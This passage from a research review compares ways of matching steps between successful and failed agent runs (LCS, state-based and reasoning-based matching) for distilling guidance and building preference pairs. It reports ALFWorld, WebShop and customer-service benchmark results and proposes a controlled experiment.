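Training on failures alone mattered about as much as the choice of matching rule. When Li and colleagues used LCS references for successful runs too, the 3B student's score in unseen rooms fell from 85.8 to 72.4, and the 4B student's airline score fell from 65.4 to 40.0. They suggest that a successful run needs no correction, so the teacher's assessment may only disturb actions that already work. Building preference pairs carries a similar risk when both runs succeeded and the rejected one was only less tidy.

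The ALFWorld differences are surprisingly large given that a little over two-thirds of the training tasks had at most one distinct reference, so all the rules make the same choice on them. The 15.7-point gap between LCS and edit distance with the 3B student must therefore come from the remaining third, and the two rules probably agree on some of those tasks as well. The gap is 21 of 134 test tasks, too many to attribute to the choice of test tasks, but Li and colleagues report repeated seeds only for the customer-service tasks. The advantage was smaller in rooms seen in training, where the 7B student completed one more of 140 tasks with LCS than with random references.

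The airline results average three seeds, but the test contains only 20 tasks and the paper's table gives no spread. Training consisted of ten updates on batches of 15 turns. It took the 4B student from 13.3% to 65.4%, and such a large gain from such brief training suggests that it mainly brought out abilities the model already had. The effect extended to 40 retail tasks with no further training, where the same student scored 69.4 with LCS, 56.2 with ordinary distillation and 43.5 with edit distance.

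In these experiments, the teacher receives the entire reference and picks out what is relevant to the student's current action. Individual steps are never compared with each other. The results therefore support LCS most directly as a way to choose which successful run to pair with a failed one. A trainer with several successes per task could use LCS to build preference pairs before deciding how to match their steps, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

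### Matching by state

A successful run can also mislead the teacher at particular steps. *When Privileged Guidance Misaligns* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference only where it applies to the student's situation. The method describes the state by a few facts, which for ALFWorld are the agent's location, what it is holding, and the location and condition (clean, hot or cool) of the relevant objects. At each turn, it looks for a point in the reference with compatible facts and a next action that the student could also take. If it finds one, the teacher's assessment contributes to training. Otherwise, the student learns only from the final reward through GRPO.

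In the mug example, the rejected agent was at the table with a dirty mug before each "look around" and again before "go to shelf". All three situations match the preferred agent's situation before "wash mug". The rejected agent's situation at the shelf with a dirty mug has no match. A trainer could use the same matches on a preference pair, comparing "wash mug" with each of the three actions the rejected agent chose instead. One of these is "go to shelf", where the agent gave up on washing, and none of the text-based rules pairs it with "wash mug". The histories differ by one or two "look around" steps, so the residual partition term would not be zero, but it should be small because the agent's prospects had hardly changed.

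Liu and colleagues tested where guidance helps by varying which turns received it. The student was a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the reference given to the teacher was the same full path in every version:

| Turns with guidance | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 71.7% |
| All | 74.6% |
| Unmatched turns only | 75.0% |
| Random turns, same number as matched | 72.3% |
| Matched turns only | 83.6% |

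The random control helps rule out the possibility that the improvement came from using less guidance, since only about 15% of turns were matched. Adding a summary of the current state and the suggested next action on matched turns raised success to 86.5%.

They also tested a different matching rule with everything else unchanged, a test missing from most of this literature. The alternative rule, which required the same current observation and a similar history of actions, reached 75.6%, compared with 86.5% for matching by state.

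Matching by similar history can miss important differences. In one recorded case, the student had already heated a mug, but the history rule matched the student to an earlier point and suggested heating it again. Such errors were rare. On 35,712 recorded turns, the history rule made only 68 matches that the state rule rejected, while the state rule found 1,775 that the history rule missed. When both found a match, they suggested the same action 99.4% of the time. Most of the benefit of matching by state therefore probably comes from recognising equivalent situations that agents reached in different ways.

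All of these comparisons with the 1.7B model used a single seed and 128 test tasks, with four attempts at each. Liu and colleagues used three seeds only for a 4B model, where their method averaged 83.8% and guidance on every turn averaged 80.2%. The standard deviations were 3.3 and 2.0 points, so the gain is not clearly larger than the variation between runs. The method also needs hand-written rules about which facts matter, and these are much easier to write for a simulated kitchen than for a conversation.

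A model's written reasoning could replace such rules. *Beyond Timestamps* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) matches turns from different runs of a task when the agent's reasoning is similar in meaning and its actions are also similar. The teacher then assesses the student's action in the matched situations as well as the original one. With a 7B model on WebShop, removing the matched situations lowered success from 78.9% to 71.9%. The method also groups neighbouring turns that seem to serve one decision, and these groups averaged 4.4 turns in ALFWorld and 2.2 in search tasks. Matching single turns one to one may therefore be too fine for some tasks.

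Lowering the similarity threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 reduced a 3B model's success on WebShop from 69.5% to 51.6%, below the 63.3% of plain GRPO. Poor matches may therefore be worse than none. But using four matched situations instead of three also lowered success, to 57.8%, and changing how sharply the method concentrates credit lowered it to about 50%. Every departure from the chosen settings lowered success by 9 to 20 points, so some of the difference probably comes from tuning and from chance variation between runs.

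### The missing test on preference pairs

No published experiment appears to compare several step-matching rules on the same preference pairs with the same loss. The ablations of TIPO and multi-level preference optimisation add or remove components but do not replace the matching rule with another. TRACER, the customer simulator of Chen and colleagues, and the medical study that compared DTW with Needleman–Wunsch did replace the rule, but only inside a reward for reinforcement learning.

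Most preference methods for agents, including all those that Chen and Yuille review, do not require matching steps after two runs have diverged. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) does not require it either. Like SEAlign, it compares branches that leave the same state, but it trains the agent to keep several successful branches instead of a single winner.

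A useful test would train on one set of recorded pairs with several matching rules, including matching by position and matching at random. Each rule should give the two sides the same total weight, because OMA's results suggest that a change in weight alone can be mistaken for the benefit of a better match. Training should continue well past the first updates, because the choice of matched steps has almost no effect early on. To reliably detect an improvement from 75% to 80%, researchers would need about 1,100 independent attempts per rule, even before allowing for differences between training runs.
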